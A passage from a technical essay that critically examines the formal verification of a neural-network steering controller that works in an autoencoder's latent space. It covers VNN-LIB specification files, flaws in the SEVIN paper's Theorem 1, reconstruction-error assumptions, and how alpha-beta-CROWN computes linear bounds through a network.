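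max( g₁(z), …, gₘ(z), min( H(z) − 0.1, 0.4 − H(z) ) ) > 0

so every code in the box is either outside the polytope or has an acceptable output. Junnarkar and colleagues used this construction to confine a check to a curved region inside a box. For a hull with thousands of faces, the formula would have thousands of terms.

Line 7 describes a violation of φ₅, which is a steering value below 0.1 or above 0.4. The verifier searches for values that make all the assertions true at once, which here means a code inside the region with such a steering value. If no such code exists, φ₅ holds, because "every code is acceptable" means the same as "there is no unacceptable code".

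The `or` in line 7 is easy to get wrong. Writing its two halves as separate assertions would make the verifier search for a steering value both below 0.1 and above 0.4. No such value exists, so every controller would pass. Swapping the numbers in lines 4 and 5 has the same effect, because no code is both above 0.5 and below −1.0. A simple precaution is to run the file once without line 7 and confirm that the verifier finds a code.

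### What "sat" means

A VNN-LIB file lists the conditions for a counterexample, so "sat" means the controller violates the specification, whereas SAT in the SEVIN paper means the controller satisfies it.

| Outcome | VNN-LIB tools | Parameshwaran and Wang |
|---|---|---|
| Holds | unsat | SAT |
| Violated | sat | UNSAT |
| Undecided | no verdict | UNSAT |

The last row follows from the paper's definition, in which a specification is SAT if the tool can show that it is true, "or else" it is UNSAT. An UNSAT result could therefore mean that α,β-CROWN found a code with a wrong steering value, or only that it failed to finish the proof. An engineer would respond differently to these two cases, since only a counterexample gives a reason to change the controller.

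Mixing up the two conventions can also hide a faulty controller. Suppose a user writes the requirement itself into line 7, as 0.1 ≤ steer ≤ 0.4, and reads "sat" as success. The verifier then reports "sat" if at least one code in the region has an acceptable output.

### What VNN-LIB can express

*Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard* (Daggitt, 2025) announced the current version on 14 December 2025, seven months after the SEVIN paper appeared, so the paper's files presumably used version 1.0. That version had no formal grammar, and Roy and colleagues report that verifiers came to read incompatible variants of it. It also assumed a single network with one input and one output. Version 2.0 has a formal grammar and gives every file an exact mathematical meaning. Both are encoded in Agda, a program that checks proofs.

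Some of the new features would suit SEVIN. A file can now declare several networks, so the decoder and the controller could stay separate. The file would then need 5,120 equations to set each pixel of the controller's input equal to the matching pixel of the decoder's output. Roy and colleagues object to the older practice of merging networks beforehand, because the verifier then checks a merged file that is not the one running in the vehicle. A specification can also refer to values inside a network, such as the decoded image in the middle of H. It can also declare two copies of the same network, so it could limit how much the steering differs between two similar codes.

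No version has operators for time. The conditions use only "and", "or", comparisons and basic arithmetic, so the specification no longer contains LTL's temporal operators when it reaches the verifier.

Not every verifier supports all of VNN-LIB version 2.0. Conforming tools report their capabilities through a standard command, and the VNN-LIB Solver Database collects these reports. In January 2026, VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, listed both versions as benchmark formats.

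### Where two bands meet

Neighbouring performance bands share an end point, and the two safety specifications meet at zero. Where neighbouring polytopes overlap, the output must therefore equal the shared limit exactly (0.1 for φ₄ and φ₅). A trained controller won't output exactly that value over a whole region of codes, so in practice one of the specifications will fail there.

The safety pair is affected too, because the autopilot's tiny corrections on a straight road can put almost identical frames into opposite groups.

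α,β-CROWN can't prove both specifications in a neighbouring pair if their regions share even one code. Junnarkar and colleagues note that it proves strict inequalities, and H(z) < 0.1 and H(z) > 0.1 can't both be true of the same code. Parameshwaran and Wang report that all five specifications hold on clean images, so the regions in each neighbouring pair must have had no code in common. If they enlarged every hull by 0.05 in all directions, as in their worked example, the original hulls in each pair must have been more than 0.1 apart.

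Codes in any gaps between the polytopes would have no performance guarantee. These would probably include codes for frames with steering values near 0.1, which occur on entering and leaving an ordinary bend. The limit of two standard deviations could create such gaps by excluding codes far from each group's mean. The polytopes' vertices would show whether the gaps exist, but the paper doesn't list them.

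Tolerances would remove the conflict. The simplest kind widens the output band by a small amount τ on each side:

z ∈ C₍ₐ,ᵦ₎ ⇒ a − τ ≤ H(z) ≤ b + τ

where a and b are the ends of the band. With τ = 0.02, a code in the overlap of φ₄ and φ₅ may have any output from 0.08 to 0.12.

A tolerance is reasonable even without overlaps, because the template uses the same range for the input labels and the output. If a frame's recorded value is 0.399, the controller's output can be only 0.001 higher before it leaves the range, while a frame in the middle of the range allows an error of 0.15. Error from the decoder must also fit within this margin. Parameshwaran and Wang aim for an autoencoder that changes the controller's output by about 1%, which is 0.004 at a steering value of 0.4.

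Widening the band suits the safety specifications less well, because φ₂ would become H(z) ≥ −0.02 and allow slight left steering on a right bend. It is better to narrow the input group and keep the requirement unchanged. If φ₂ covers only frames with steering values of at least 0.05, the output can be off by 0.05 before its sign is wrong. Frames between −0.05 and 0.05 would then fall under φ₄ alone, which is sensible because the sign hardly matters on a straight road. With either kind of tolerance, one should fix the amount before running the verifier, to avoid the temptation to widen the band until the proof succeeds.

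### Steering limits and staying in the lane

None of the five specifications mentions the car's position, and a controller can satisfy all of them and still leave the lane. Suppose that a steering value of 0.4 keeps the car on a bend with a radius of 25 metres, and that the curvature of its path is proportional to the steering value. A value of 0.1, which φ₅ also accepts, then gives a radius of 100 metres. After s metres, the sideways distance between the two paths is roughly

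½ (1/25 − 1/100) s² = 0.015 s²

A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.5-metre lane has 0.85 metres to spare on each side. It reaches the edge of the lane after about 7.5 metres, or three quarters of a second at 36 km/h. Later frames would show the car drifting and might lead the controller to correct its course, but a specification for one frame doesn't cover that correction or prevent the output from jumping between 0.1 and 0.4 on consecutive frames.

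The specifications also can't cover collisions, because the controller outputs only a steering value, with no braking to specify, and the cropped images show little besides lane markings. "Safety" in the paper means that the controller steers to the same side as the autopilot did on similar frames, or goes straight. Requirements about where the car ends up are usually written as reach-avoid specifications, which name a region to reach and a region never to enter, and they need a model of the car's motion.

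### Letting another network state the condition

Bands are a crude substitute for the correct steering value of each image, which no formula provides. A second network could estimate it. Xie, Kersting and Neider, in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, presented at the IJCAI conference in 2022, developed a language for such requirements called NESAL, the Neuro-Symbolic Assertion Language. In NESAL, the requirement for right bends could read

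{ true }  a ← F(x) ∧ b ← g(x)  { b = yes → a ≥ 0 }

The first bracket holds conditions on the inputs, of which there are none here. The middle part runs the controller F and a second network g on the same image, and the last bracket states what must then be true. Xie and colleagues call g a specification network. Here it would be a classifier that recognises right bends. Their own example uses a stop-sign detector and a controller that must slow down.

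NESAL can also express the requirement that two networks give nearly the same output. If g predicted the correct steering value, the specification could require |F(x) − g(x)| ≤ τ for every image x. This would eliminate the bands and the conflicts where they meet.

The main gain over SEVIN is that the condition applies to each image separately. SEVIN assigns one range of actions to every code in a polytope, even if a blend of two codes decodes to a bend in the other direction. A specification network could exclude that image. However, g must be accurate. If it misses a right bend, the proof doesn't cover that image, and if it classifies noise as a right bend, the verifier may return the noise as a counterexample.

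To reduce noisy counterexamples, Xie and colleagues add an autoencoder to the specification and check only images that it reconstructs to within a distance ε. SEVIN also relies on an autoencoder to recognise realistic images, but it searches over codes and covers only exact outputs of the decoder. With the NESAL condition, the verifier searches over pixels and can also consider images near those outputs. In the experiment with handwritten digits, the two counterexamples shown with this condition resemble digits, while those found without it are mostly random noise.

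Xie and colleagues ran 2,200 checks on small networks, with at most three hidden layers of 35 neurons each, and the traffic-sign images were only 16 by 16 pixels. One traffic-sign specification required that whenever g detects a given sign, the classifier under test outputs that sign. The verifier proved this for every network, but Xie and colleagues believe the proofs are vacuous. At such low resolution, g probably never detected the sign, so the condition never applied. Swapped limits in a VNN-LIB file cause the same problem, and the same precaution works here, which is to first have the verifier search for any image on which g detects the sign.

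Xie and colleagues advise training the specification network on different data than the network under test, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two don't share errors. They suggest that regulators might one day supply such networks. SEVIN doesn't follow their advice, since it trains its autoencoder and controller on the same recordings.

The classifier that Cheng and colleagues used on the Audi network, which they call an input property characterizer, shares even more with the network under test, because it takes its input from that network's late layers instead of the image. This makes verification faster, because the verifier can skip the earlier layers and analyse only the last few. But it can also conceal errors. If the early layers represent a right bend as a straight road, the classifier will probably misclassify it too, and the proof will then leave out the images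 on which the network is likely to steer wrongly.

Late layers also discard much of the information in the image. When Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on late-layer outputs to detect vehicles in adjacent lanes, it did little better than chance. They suggest that the network had dropped that information because its output didn't depend on it. A requirement about other traffic would therefore need a classifier that takes the image itself as input, as in NESAL.

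For imperfect classifiers, Cheng and colleagues offer a statistical guarantee with probability 1 − γ, provided the network also behaves safely on any training images that the classifier misses. γ is the probability that an image shows a right bend and the classifier misses it. The guarantee can look stronger than it is when right bends are rare. If 5% of frames show right bends and the classifier misses a fifth of them, γ is 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.01, so the guarantee is 99% even though the proof doesn't cover one in five right-bend frames. Reporting the share of right bends that the classifier misses would be less misleading.

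## Joining the decoder to the controller, and what the proof then covers

The specifications limit the output of H, the network that Parameshwaran and Wang build by feeding the decoder's image straight into the controller:

H(z) = F(D(z))

Joining the two networks takes no further training and leaves their weights unchanged. Dropout, which randomly switched off units in the decoder during training, no longer applies. The verifier's only inputs are the eight code numbers, and the 5,120 pixels become intermediate values inside H.

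Other groups join networks in the same way. Ladner and colleagues describe a competition benchmark from Stony Brook University in which a generator takes a distance and four noise values and produces a camera image of a vehicle at that distance. A second network estimates the distance from the image, and the verifier checks whether the estimate matches the distance given to the generator. SEVIN has no comparable check on its decoder. Such a check could test Lemma 2, the claim that every code in a polytope decodes to an image for which that polytope's action is correct. It would join the decoder to a separately trained network that estimates which way the road bends, and verify the estimate over the whole polytope.

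### What Theorem 1 proves

Write D(C) for the set of all images that the decoder produces from codes in the polytope C. Theorem 1 in the SEVIN paper is then

min F(x) over x ∈ D(C) = min H(z) over z ∈ C

This follows by substitution. Every image x in D(C) equals D(z) for some code z in C, so its action is F(x) = F(D(z)) = H(z). Both sides therefore take the minimum, or the maximum, of the same set of numbers. The argument works for any decoder, however bad. If a decoder returned a plain grey image for every code, the theorem would still hold, and if the controller steered straight on grey, the straight-road specification φ₄ would hold too.

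The published proof is longer. It uses Lemmas 1 and 2, the piecewise linearity of networks with ReLU units (which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through), and a claim that the decoder is a "bijective linear mapping" within each linear region. Bijective here means that each decoded image comes from exactly one code. Parameshwaran and Wang don't prove this claim, and it can be false. If fewer than eight units in some layer are active throughout a region, that layer passes on fewer than eight independent numbers, and different codes in the region decode to the same image.

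The theorem also mentions local minima, for which the equivalence isn't true in general. Take a decoder with one input and one output, D(z) = |z|, which two ReLU units can compute, and let F(x) = −x and C = [−1, 2]. Then H(z) = −|z| has a local minimum of −1 at z = −1, the left end of the interval. The decoded value there is x = 1, but F has no local minimum at 1 because it keeps decreasing until x = 2. The overall minimum is −2 for both H and F, and verification depends only on the overall minimum.

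The serious problem is at the end of the proof, where Parameshwaran and Wang take a result about D(C) and restate it for Xᵢ, the recorded frames that go with the action, as if the two sets were the same. But the decoder has only eight inputs, so D(C) is at most an eight-dimensional surface in a 5,120-dimensional space. A real camera adds a little noise to every pixel, and eight numbers can't reproduce 5,120 independent disturbances, so a real frame will almost never lie exactly on the surface.

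Suppose the controller outputs −0.01 on a right-bend frame and 0.005 on the decoder's reconstruction of it. If H is at least zero throughout the region, the verifier correctly reports that the safety specification φ₂ holds, even though the controller steers left on the frame itself. *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) lists SEVIN's autoencoder among the stand-ins for the camera that either miss some of the variation in the sensor's images or are intractable to verify in closed loop.

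It's also hard to describe in ordinary terms which images D(C) does contain. Akinwande and colleagues note that when latent variables have no physical meaning, people can't tell which conditions a guarantee over a set of them covers. For instance, they can't tell from a polytope's coordinates whether it includes worn lane lines or a bend with a 50-metre radius. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (2025) attributes this to a conflict of aims in generative models generally, because their latent variables are meant to produce varied images, while verification needs a tight set of physically grounded ones.

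### The sigmoid at the end of the decoder

Theorem 1 assumes that the decoder and the controller both use ReLU units, which would make H piecewise linear. But the decoder that Parameshwaran and Wang trained ends in a sigmoid,

s(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

This S-shaped function keeps every pixel between 0 and 1. It is curved, so H isn't piecewise linear.

The substitution argument doesn't depend on this, but the published proof also argues that minima lie at the vertices or along the edges of linear regions. That fails with a sigmoid, even for a decoder with one code number and two pixels:

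D(z) = ( s(z − 1), s(−z − 1) ),  F(x) = x₁ + x₂

On the interval from −2 to 2, H is 0.78 at both ends and falls to its minimum of 0.54 at z = 0. The sigmoid is the only nonlinear part of this H, so there is no vertex or kink at zero.

The sigmoid rules out some verifiers. Akinwande and colleagues describe mixed-integer encodings, which represent a piecewise-linear network exactly by using a binary variable for each ReLU whose state is uncertain. These encodings can't represent H exactly because the sigmoid isn't piecewise linear. α,β-CROWN can still handle H because it can bound a sigmoid between straight lines, so the mismatch doesn't invalidate the reported results. One could make the theorem's assumption true by replacing the sigmoid with ReLU(t) − ReLU(t − 1), which clips each pixel to the range from 0 to 1, and retraining the decoder.

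### From a decoded image to a camera frame

To say anything about a real frame, the proof needs a link between the frame and its reconstruction. Parameshwaran and Wang state one as Assumption 1, though their proof of Theorem 1 never uses it. Write x̂ = D(E(x)) for the reconstruction of x. The assumption is that

|F(x̂) − F(x)| ≤ ε

so the controller gives nearly the same action for both. (The paper uses the letter ε for the enlargement of the polytope too, but the two quantities are unrelated.)

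Now suppose the verifier has proved that a ≤ H(z) ≤ b for every code in C, and let x be a real frame whose code E(x) lies in C. The controller's action on the reconstruction is

F(x̂) = F(D(E(x))) = H(E(x))

which lies between a and b. The action on the frame itself differs from this by at most ε, so

a − ε ≤ F(x) ≤ b + ε

The proof therefore applies to any real frame, with the band widened by ε, if the frame's code lies in C and Assumption 1 holds for it.

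If ε is a constant 0.004, which is the paper's 1% target at a steering value of 0.4, the results carry over as follows.

| Specification | Proved for codes in C | Follows for a real frame |
|---|---|---|
| φ₅, performance | 0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.4 | 0.096 ≤ F(x) ≤ 0.404 |
| φ₄, performance | −0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.1 | −0.104 ≤ F(x) ≤ 0.104 |
| φ₂, safety | H(z) ≥ 0 | F(x) ≥ −0.004 |

The change is harmless for the performance bands. If a value of 0.4 keeps the car on a bend with a radius of 25 metres, 0.404 corresponds to 24.75 metres. But the safety specification has a limit of zero, so any error can change the sign. A value of −0.004 is a very slight left turn, with a radius of 2,500 metres on the same scale, and wouldn't endanger anyone by itself. However, the proof no longer shows that the controller never steers left on a right bend, which is what the specification requires.

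The 1% target could also mean 1% of each frame's own action, in which case the sign does carry over to F(x). If F(x) were negative, F(x̂) could be at most 0.99 F(x), which is also negative and contradicts the proof that H is never below zero. But this version of the assumption is hard to satisfy on nearly straight roads. The allowed error would be only 0.00001 for a frame with an action of 0.001, and zero for a frame with an action of exactly zero.

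A better solution is to prove stricter bounds on H. If the verifier proves that H(z) lies between a + ε and b − ε, then F(x) lies between a and b. For right bends, that means proving H(z) ≥ 0.004. A controller will probably fail this check unless the region excludes frames with recorded values close to zero. The existing proofs may already establish the stricter bounds, since α,β-CROWN computes numerical bounds on H. But readers can't tell, because Parameshwaran and Wang report only whether each specification held and how long the check took.

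The car could check the condition on the code while driving, by encoding each frame and testing whether the result lies in a polytope. Many frames may fall outside because of the limit of two standard deviations. The car could also check Assumption 1 on each frame, by running the controller on both the frame and its reconstruction. But by then it would know F(x) and which polytope the code is in, so it could compare the action with the band directly, without the proof. The proof is useful because it gives an answer before the drive, so ε has to be known before the drive too.

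### Measuring ε and guaranteeing it

Parameshwaran and Wang call ε a measurable quantity that depends only on how well the autoencoder has been trained. They give the 1% target but no measured value. It would be easy to measure ε by running the controller on each validation frame and on its reconstruction, then taking the largest difference between the two outputs. The average difference would not be enough, because the argument above applies to every frame.

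Even the largest difference in a dataset isn't a bound for other images. If 1,000 independent test frames all stay within ε, one can say with 95% confidence that at most about 0.3% of frames from the same source exceed it. At 30 frames a second, 0.3% is one frame every 11 seconds. Each frame from a single drive closely resembles the one before, so the frames aren't independent and 1,000 of them provide much weaker evidence. The result also wouldn't apply to another track or camera.

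Training doesn't directly minimize ε, because the loss compares pixels and doesn't involve the controller. Suppose a lane line takes up 80 of the 5,120 pixels and differs from the road by 0.5 in brightness. Erasing the line would add only about 0.004 to the mean squared error, but the controller might steer quite differently without it. Adding the difference between F(x̂) and F(x) to the loss would help, but the autoencoder would then be fitted to one controller and need retraining for another.

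A better decoder also can't recover information that the encoder discards. If two frames have the same code, they have the same reconstruction, for which the controller outputs a single action. If the controller outputs 0.10 for one original frame and 0.14 for the other, at least one of those actions must differ from the reconstruction's action by 0.02 or more, whichever decoder is used.

Guaranteeing ε would require a proof that

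|F(x) − F(D(E(x)))| ≤ ε for every x in X

This is a verification problem with 5,120 inputs, and it requires a definition of X, the set of realistic images. SEVIN uses an autoencoder to avoid both difficulties. An alternative is to bound the pixel error and multiply it by the most that the controller's output can change per unit of change in the image, but small errors add up over so many pixels. If the typical error per pixel is 0.02, the distance between the frame and its reconstruction is 0.02 × √5,120, or about 1.4. For this method to keep the steering error below 0.004, the controller's output could change by no more than 0.003 per unit of distance.

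An earlier experiment gives an idea of how much computation it takes to certify reconstruction errors. In *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (2020), the researchers trained a variational autoencoder on MNIST's handwritten digits and looked for guaranteed limits on its reconstruction error when the code may vary within a box. A simple way to get such a limit is to compute the range of values each output pixel can take, then assume every pixel is at the end of its range farther from the original. The researchers set a threshold of 40.97 for the squared error, equivalent to a typical error of about 0.23 for each of a digit's 784 pixels. Each check took up to seven hours on one graphics processor and covered only variations in one image's code, whereas Assumption 1 has to hold for every image the camera might record.

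### Guarantees that go through the encoder

Reconstruction error can be avoided altogether. In *Scalable Formal Verification via Autoencoder Latent Space Abstraction*, Reed, Laurenti and Lahijanian (2025) aim to make results proved in an autoencoder's latent space hold for the original system. The paper was submitted in December 2025 and later retitled *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space*. It studies dynamical systems, in which the current state determines the next one, rather than camera images. The rule that governs the system is unknown, so they use recorded examples of its behavior to try to find starting states from which it reaches a goal without entering an unsafe region.

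Reed and colleagues' guarantee relies on the encoder. If they verify a cell q of the latent space, the result covers every original state in the domain whose code lies in q. Nothing has to be decoded, so the guarantee doesn't depend on how well the decoder reconstructs a state. They do train a decoder to help the codes keep enough information, but they write that the decoder comes with no guarantee of correctness.

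The first step is to find where the goal and unsafe regions lie in the latent space. Reed and colleagues sample points from each region, encode them, take the convex hull and enlarge it by a ball. SEVIN builds its polytopes similarly, but Parameshwaran and Wang choose a margin of 0.05 in their example. Reed and colleagues calculate theirs from the number of samples, the required confidence and the maximum factor by which the encoder can stretch distances, so that the enlarged hull contains the whole encoded region with high probability. With N samples and n latent dimensions, their margin shrinks in proportion to N^(−1/n). Halving it takes four times as many samples in two dimensions, and 256 times as many in the eight dimensions that SEVIN uses.

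The next difficulty is that one code can stand for many states. Reed and colleagues give the example of a system with two variables that change by

x′ = x + y,  y′ = 0.1x − y

and an encoder that keeps only the sum, z = x + y. The next code is then 1.1x, which z alone doesn't determine. The states (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have the code 1, but their next codes are 1.1 and 0. So the method predicts a set of possible next codes, using Gaussian process regression, which estimates a function from samples and can also bound the error. It then divides the latent space into cells, records every move between cells that it can't rule out, and checks all the resulting paths. If every path from a cell satisfies the requirement, so does every original state with a code in that cell, with a confidence of at least 1 − δ. The experiments use a confidence of at least 99.99%.

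The guarantee depends on several assumptions. The encoder must be a convex function, with further restrictions so that the states sharing a code form one connected set. Reed and colleagues admit that convexity limits what the latent space can express. The domain, the goal and the unsafe regions must be convex and bounded, and the user must know where the system can go in one step from the domain. There can be no noise, and the system must behave smoothly enough for the regression's error bounds to apply. The 99.99% figure comes from the sampling of regions and doesn't account for the chance that one of these assumptions is false.

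Reed and colleagues' largest test is a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using 24 distance readings. The autoencoder reduces 26 numbers to two, and the method verified an average of about 48% of the latent space's volume over five runs. Building the model of cells and moves took about 1.7 hours per run. The distance readings jump when a beam passes the edge of an obstacle, so the original system isn't smooth. Reed and colleagues argue that their regression model covers the jumps conservatively, which leaves more of the space unverified.

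The method doesn't transfer easily to cameras. Someone can write down the coordinates of an obstacle in a room, but not the set of images that show a right bend. That set isn't convex either, because averaging two frames with lane lines in different places superimposes both sets of lines. SEVIN could borrow only the use of the encoder and try to prove that F(x) is acceptable for every image x whose code lies in C. But the encoder reduces every possible 5,120-pixel image to eight numbers, so each code in C probably also belongs to a great many images that look nothing like a road. The controller would almost certainly fail on some of them, unless the specification defined what a realistic image is and excluded the rest.

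## How α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed bounds

To check a specification such as φ₅, α,β-CROWN computes guaranteed lower and upper bounds on H over a region of codes. It encloses each nonlinear operation in the network between two straight lines, then combines these lines into one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound on H. Over a box, the minimum of the lower bound and the maximum of the upper bound can each be computed with one line of arithmetic.

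α,β-CROWN builds on methods from three papers. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, which carries linear bounds backwards through a network layer by layer. CROWN took about a minute on one processor core to certify a robustness radius for a network of more than 10,000 units, whereas an exact solver could take several hours on a network of 300. It was written for plain feed-forward networks, and researchers had to rework the derivation by hand for other designs. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi and colleagues, 2020) automated that work with auto_LiRPA, a software library for general models written in PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework. *Fast and Complete* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2020; published at ICLR 2021) tuned the slopes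 of the bounding lines by gradient descent, a technique that later work calls α-CROWN. The β stands for an addition that matters only once the verifier starts splitting the problem.

### The network as a graph

α,β-CROWN treats a network as a computation graph. Each node is one elementary operation, such as a matrix multiplication or a ReLU, and each edge passes a result on to the next operation. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, a tutorial for control engineers, require the graph to be acyclic, which means that no path of edges leads back to where it started. In the graph of H, the decoded image is an inner node like any other, so joining the two networks creates no special case.

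A network with one code number is small enough to work through by hand:

H(z) = 0.2 + 0.2·ReLU(z) − 0.2·ReLU(z − 0.5),  −1 ≤ z ≤ 1

Suppose the requirement is 0.1 ≤ H(z) ≤ 0.32. H equals 0.2 for negative z, rises to 0.3 at z = 0.5 and stays there, so the requirement holds. A network with eight inputs and thousands of units can't be checked from a plot, so a verifier has to work from its computation graph.

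| Node | Operation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| z | input | −1 to 1 |
| y | z − 0.5 | −1.5 to 0.5 |
| r₁ | ReLU(z) | 0 to 1 |
| r₂ | ReLU(y) | 0 to 0.5 |
| H | 0.2 + 0.2r₁ − 0.2r₂ | to be bounded |

### Enclosing a ReLU between two lines

A linear relaxation of an operation is a pair of linear functions that bound its result from below and above over a stated range of inputs. An operation that only multiplies by constants and adds is its own relaxation, so only the nonlinear operations introduce error.

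Take a unit r = ReLU(y) whose input lies between l and u. If l is at least zero, the unit passes its input through and r = y exactly. If u is at most zero, r = 0 exactly. The remaining case, l < 0 < u, is an unstable unit, whose graph has a kink inside the range. Three inequalities then hold:

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ y,  r ≤ u(y − l)/(u − l)

Together they define a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The graph of the ReLU follows the two lower edges, and the upper edge joins its endpoints.

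A linear-programming solver can work with all three edges, but it is slow and makes poor use of graphics processors. Bound propagation needs a single lower line, so it replaces the two lower edges with

r ≥ αy,  0 ≤ α ≤ 1

The lower bound r ≥ αy holds for every α between 0 and 1. When y is negative, r is zero and αy is at most zero. When y is positive, r equals y and αy is at most y. A slope of 0 gives the triangle's flat edge, a slope of 1 gives its diagonal edge, and slopes in between give lines through the corner at the origin.

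Zhang and colleagues set α to 1 if u is at least as large as |l|, and to 0 otherwise. This choice minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. An earlier method, Fast-Lin, required the lower line to be parallel to the upper one. Dropping that restriction raised the certified robustness radius by up to 26%.

In the small network, both ReLUs are unstable. Their lines are

α₁z ≤ r₁ ≤ 0.5z + 0.5

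α₂y ≤ r₂ ≤ 0.25y + 0.375

### Sigmoids and convolutions

The sigmoid s(t) at the end of the decoder is a smooth curve that bends upwards to the left of zero and downwards to the right. Zhang and colleagues choose the bounding lines based on the direction of the bend.

| Range of t | Upper line | Lower line |
|---|---|---|
| Positive only | tangent at any point in the range | chord between the end points |
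| Negative only | chord between the end points | tangent at any point in the range |
| Both signs | through the left end point, touching the curve at some t ≥ 0 | through the right end point, touching the curve at some t ≤ 0 |

In the last row, a binary search finds the point where the line touches the curve. If that point lies outside the range, the bound is the chord instead.

For t between −2 and 2, the lines touch the curve at about ±0.92. Rounded outwards so that they remain valid, they are

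0.204t + 0.472 ≤ s(t) ≤ 0.204t + 0.528

The pixel's brightness is therefore uncertain by less than 0.06 for a given t. For t between −0.5 and 0.5, a range a quarter as wide, the lines are about 0.001 apart. The gap shrinks by a factor of more than 40 because a short piece of a smooth curve is nearly straight. The total effect on the steering bound is the sum of these gaps over all 5,120 pixels, each multiplied by the absolute value of that pixel's coefficient in the bound.

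Convolutions and transposed convolutions add no error because they only multiply by constants and add. A convolution slides a small grid of weights across an image and outputs a weighted sum at each position. A transposed convolution, common in image decoders, spreads each input number over a patch of outputs.

They also swap roles when the bounds travel backwards. Take a convolution in one dimension with weights 1 and 2, which turns three inputs p, q and s into two outputs, p + 2q and q + 2s. Suppose the bound so far has coefficients c₁ and c₂ on these outputs. Then

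c₁(p + 2q) + c₂(q + 2s) = c₁p + (2c₁ + c₂)q + 2c₂s

Applying a transposed convolution with the same weights to c₁ and c₂ gives the new coefficients c₁, 2c₁ + c₂ and 2c₂, so the verifier can reuse the fast routines that run transposed convolutions in ordinary networks. Li and colleagues list convolution, transposed convolution, ReLU, sigmoid, reshaping and dropout among the supported operators.

### The backward pass

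The pass starts at the output, where H is its own exact bound, and moves towards the input. At every stage, a linear expression in the values of some inner nodes is guaranteed to bound H from above (or from below, for the lower bound). Each step rewrites this expression in terms of earlier nodes.

Suppose the expression contains the term c·r, where r is a nonlinear unit with the relaxation

a_L y + b_L ≤ r ≤ a_U y + b_U

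The sign of c determines which line to use. For an upper bound on H, a positive c calls for the upper line, because a larger r makes the term larger. A negative c calls for the lower line, because there a smaller r makes the term larger. Writing c⁺ = max(c, 0) and c⁻ = min(c, 0) covers both cases in one formula:

c·r ≤ (c⁺a_U + c⁻a_L) y + c⁺b_U + c⁻b_L

The lower bound exchanges the two lines:

c·r ≥ (c⁺a_L + c⁻a_U) y + c⁺b_L + c⁻b_U

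A linear layer y = Wx + b requires no choice of relaxation. If A is the row of coefficients on y, the coefficients on x are AW, and Ab is added to the constant.

The upper bound for the small network starts from

H = 0.2 + 0.2r₁ − 0.2r₂

The coefficient of r₁ is positive, so r₁ gives way to its upper line. The coefficient of r₂ is negative, so r₂ gives way to its lower line:

H ≤ 0.2 + 0.2(0.5z + 0.5) − 0.2α₂y = 0.3 + 0.1z − 0.2α₂y

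Substituting y = z − 0.5 leaves only the input:

H ≤ 0.3 + 0.1α₂ + (0.1 − 0.2α₂) z

The input z reaches the output along two paths, so its final coefficient is the sum of the contributions from both. auto_LiRPA computes such sums for any graph by processing each node only after every later node that uses its result, adding up the coefficients as they arrive. Xu and colleagues prove that when the algorithm stops, only input nodes have coefficients left and the inequality holds for every input in the region. The procedure resembles backpropagation, the standard way to compute gradients, but uses relaxations in place of derivatives. According to Li and colleagues, one pass also takes about as much computation as a gradient.

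The last step turns the linear expression into a number. Over a box ℓ ≤ x ≤ u, the minimum of a·x + b is

a⁺·ℓ + a⁻·u + b

where a⁺ and a⁻ again hold the positive and negative parts. Each input with a positive coefficient goes to its lower end and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper end. For instance, 0.02z₁ − 0.05z₂ + 0.2 has its minimum over −1 ≤ z₁, z₂ ≤ 1 at z₁ = −1 and z₂ = 1, where it is 0.13. The maximum uses the opposite ends.

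For the small network, the maximum over −1 ≤ z ≤ 1 is 0.3 + 0.1α₂ + |0.1 − 0.2α₂|, which depends on the slope α₂.

| α₂ | Linear upper bound | Largest value on [−1, 1] |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 + 0.1z | 0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 1 | 0.4 − 0.1z | 0.50 |

All three numbers are correct upper limits for a function that never exceeds 0.3. None is low enough to prove H ≤ 0.32.

For the lower bound, r₁ takes its lower line and r₂ its upper line:

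H ≥ 0.2 + 0.2α₁z − 0.2(0.25y + 0.375) = 0.15 + (0.2α₁ − 0.05) z

The minimum, 0.15 − |0.2α₁ − 0.05|, is highest at α₁ = 0.25, where the bound no longer depends on z and equals 0.15. This proves the lower half of the requirement, H ≥ 0.1.

The same final step would work for SEVIN's polytopes. A linear function over a convex hull reaches its minimum at a vertex, so we can find the minimum by evaluating a·z + b at each vertex. Expanding the hull by a ball of radius ε lowers the minimum by ε times the length of a, so we can still compute it even though the rounded shape has no finite list of vertices. Li and colleagues mention polytopes as possible input sets for auto_LiRPA but describe the complete verifier as supporting only boxes.

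### Bounds on the inner units come first

The lines for each ReLU depend on l and u, the limits on its input, so the verifier needs those limits before it can start the backward pass from the output. They are obvious in the small network, but in a deep network the input of a unit in the tenth layer is a complicated function of the code.

The tightest standard way to get these limits is to treat the unit's input as the output of a smaller network and run a backward pass from there. That pass needs relaxations of all the earlier layers, so the verifier works through the network from front to back. For H, it must bound the inputs of all 5,120 sigmoids in terms of the eight code numbers before it can bound the controller's first layer. Because each layer requires its own pass through all the layers before it, Zhang and colleagues calculate that the total time grows with the square of the number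 of layers. Attaching a decoder increases this time by adding layers, even though it shrinks the input.

In the auto_LiRPA paper, Xu and colleagues describe two options that take less computation and use the backward pass only for the output. One computes the inner limits with interval arithmetic. The other propagates linear bounds forwards, giving each unit an upper and a lower bound that are linear functions of the network's input. Forward bounds suit H well because each bound needs only eight coefficients, compared with 5,120 for a network that takes the image as input.

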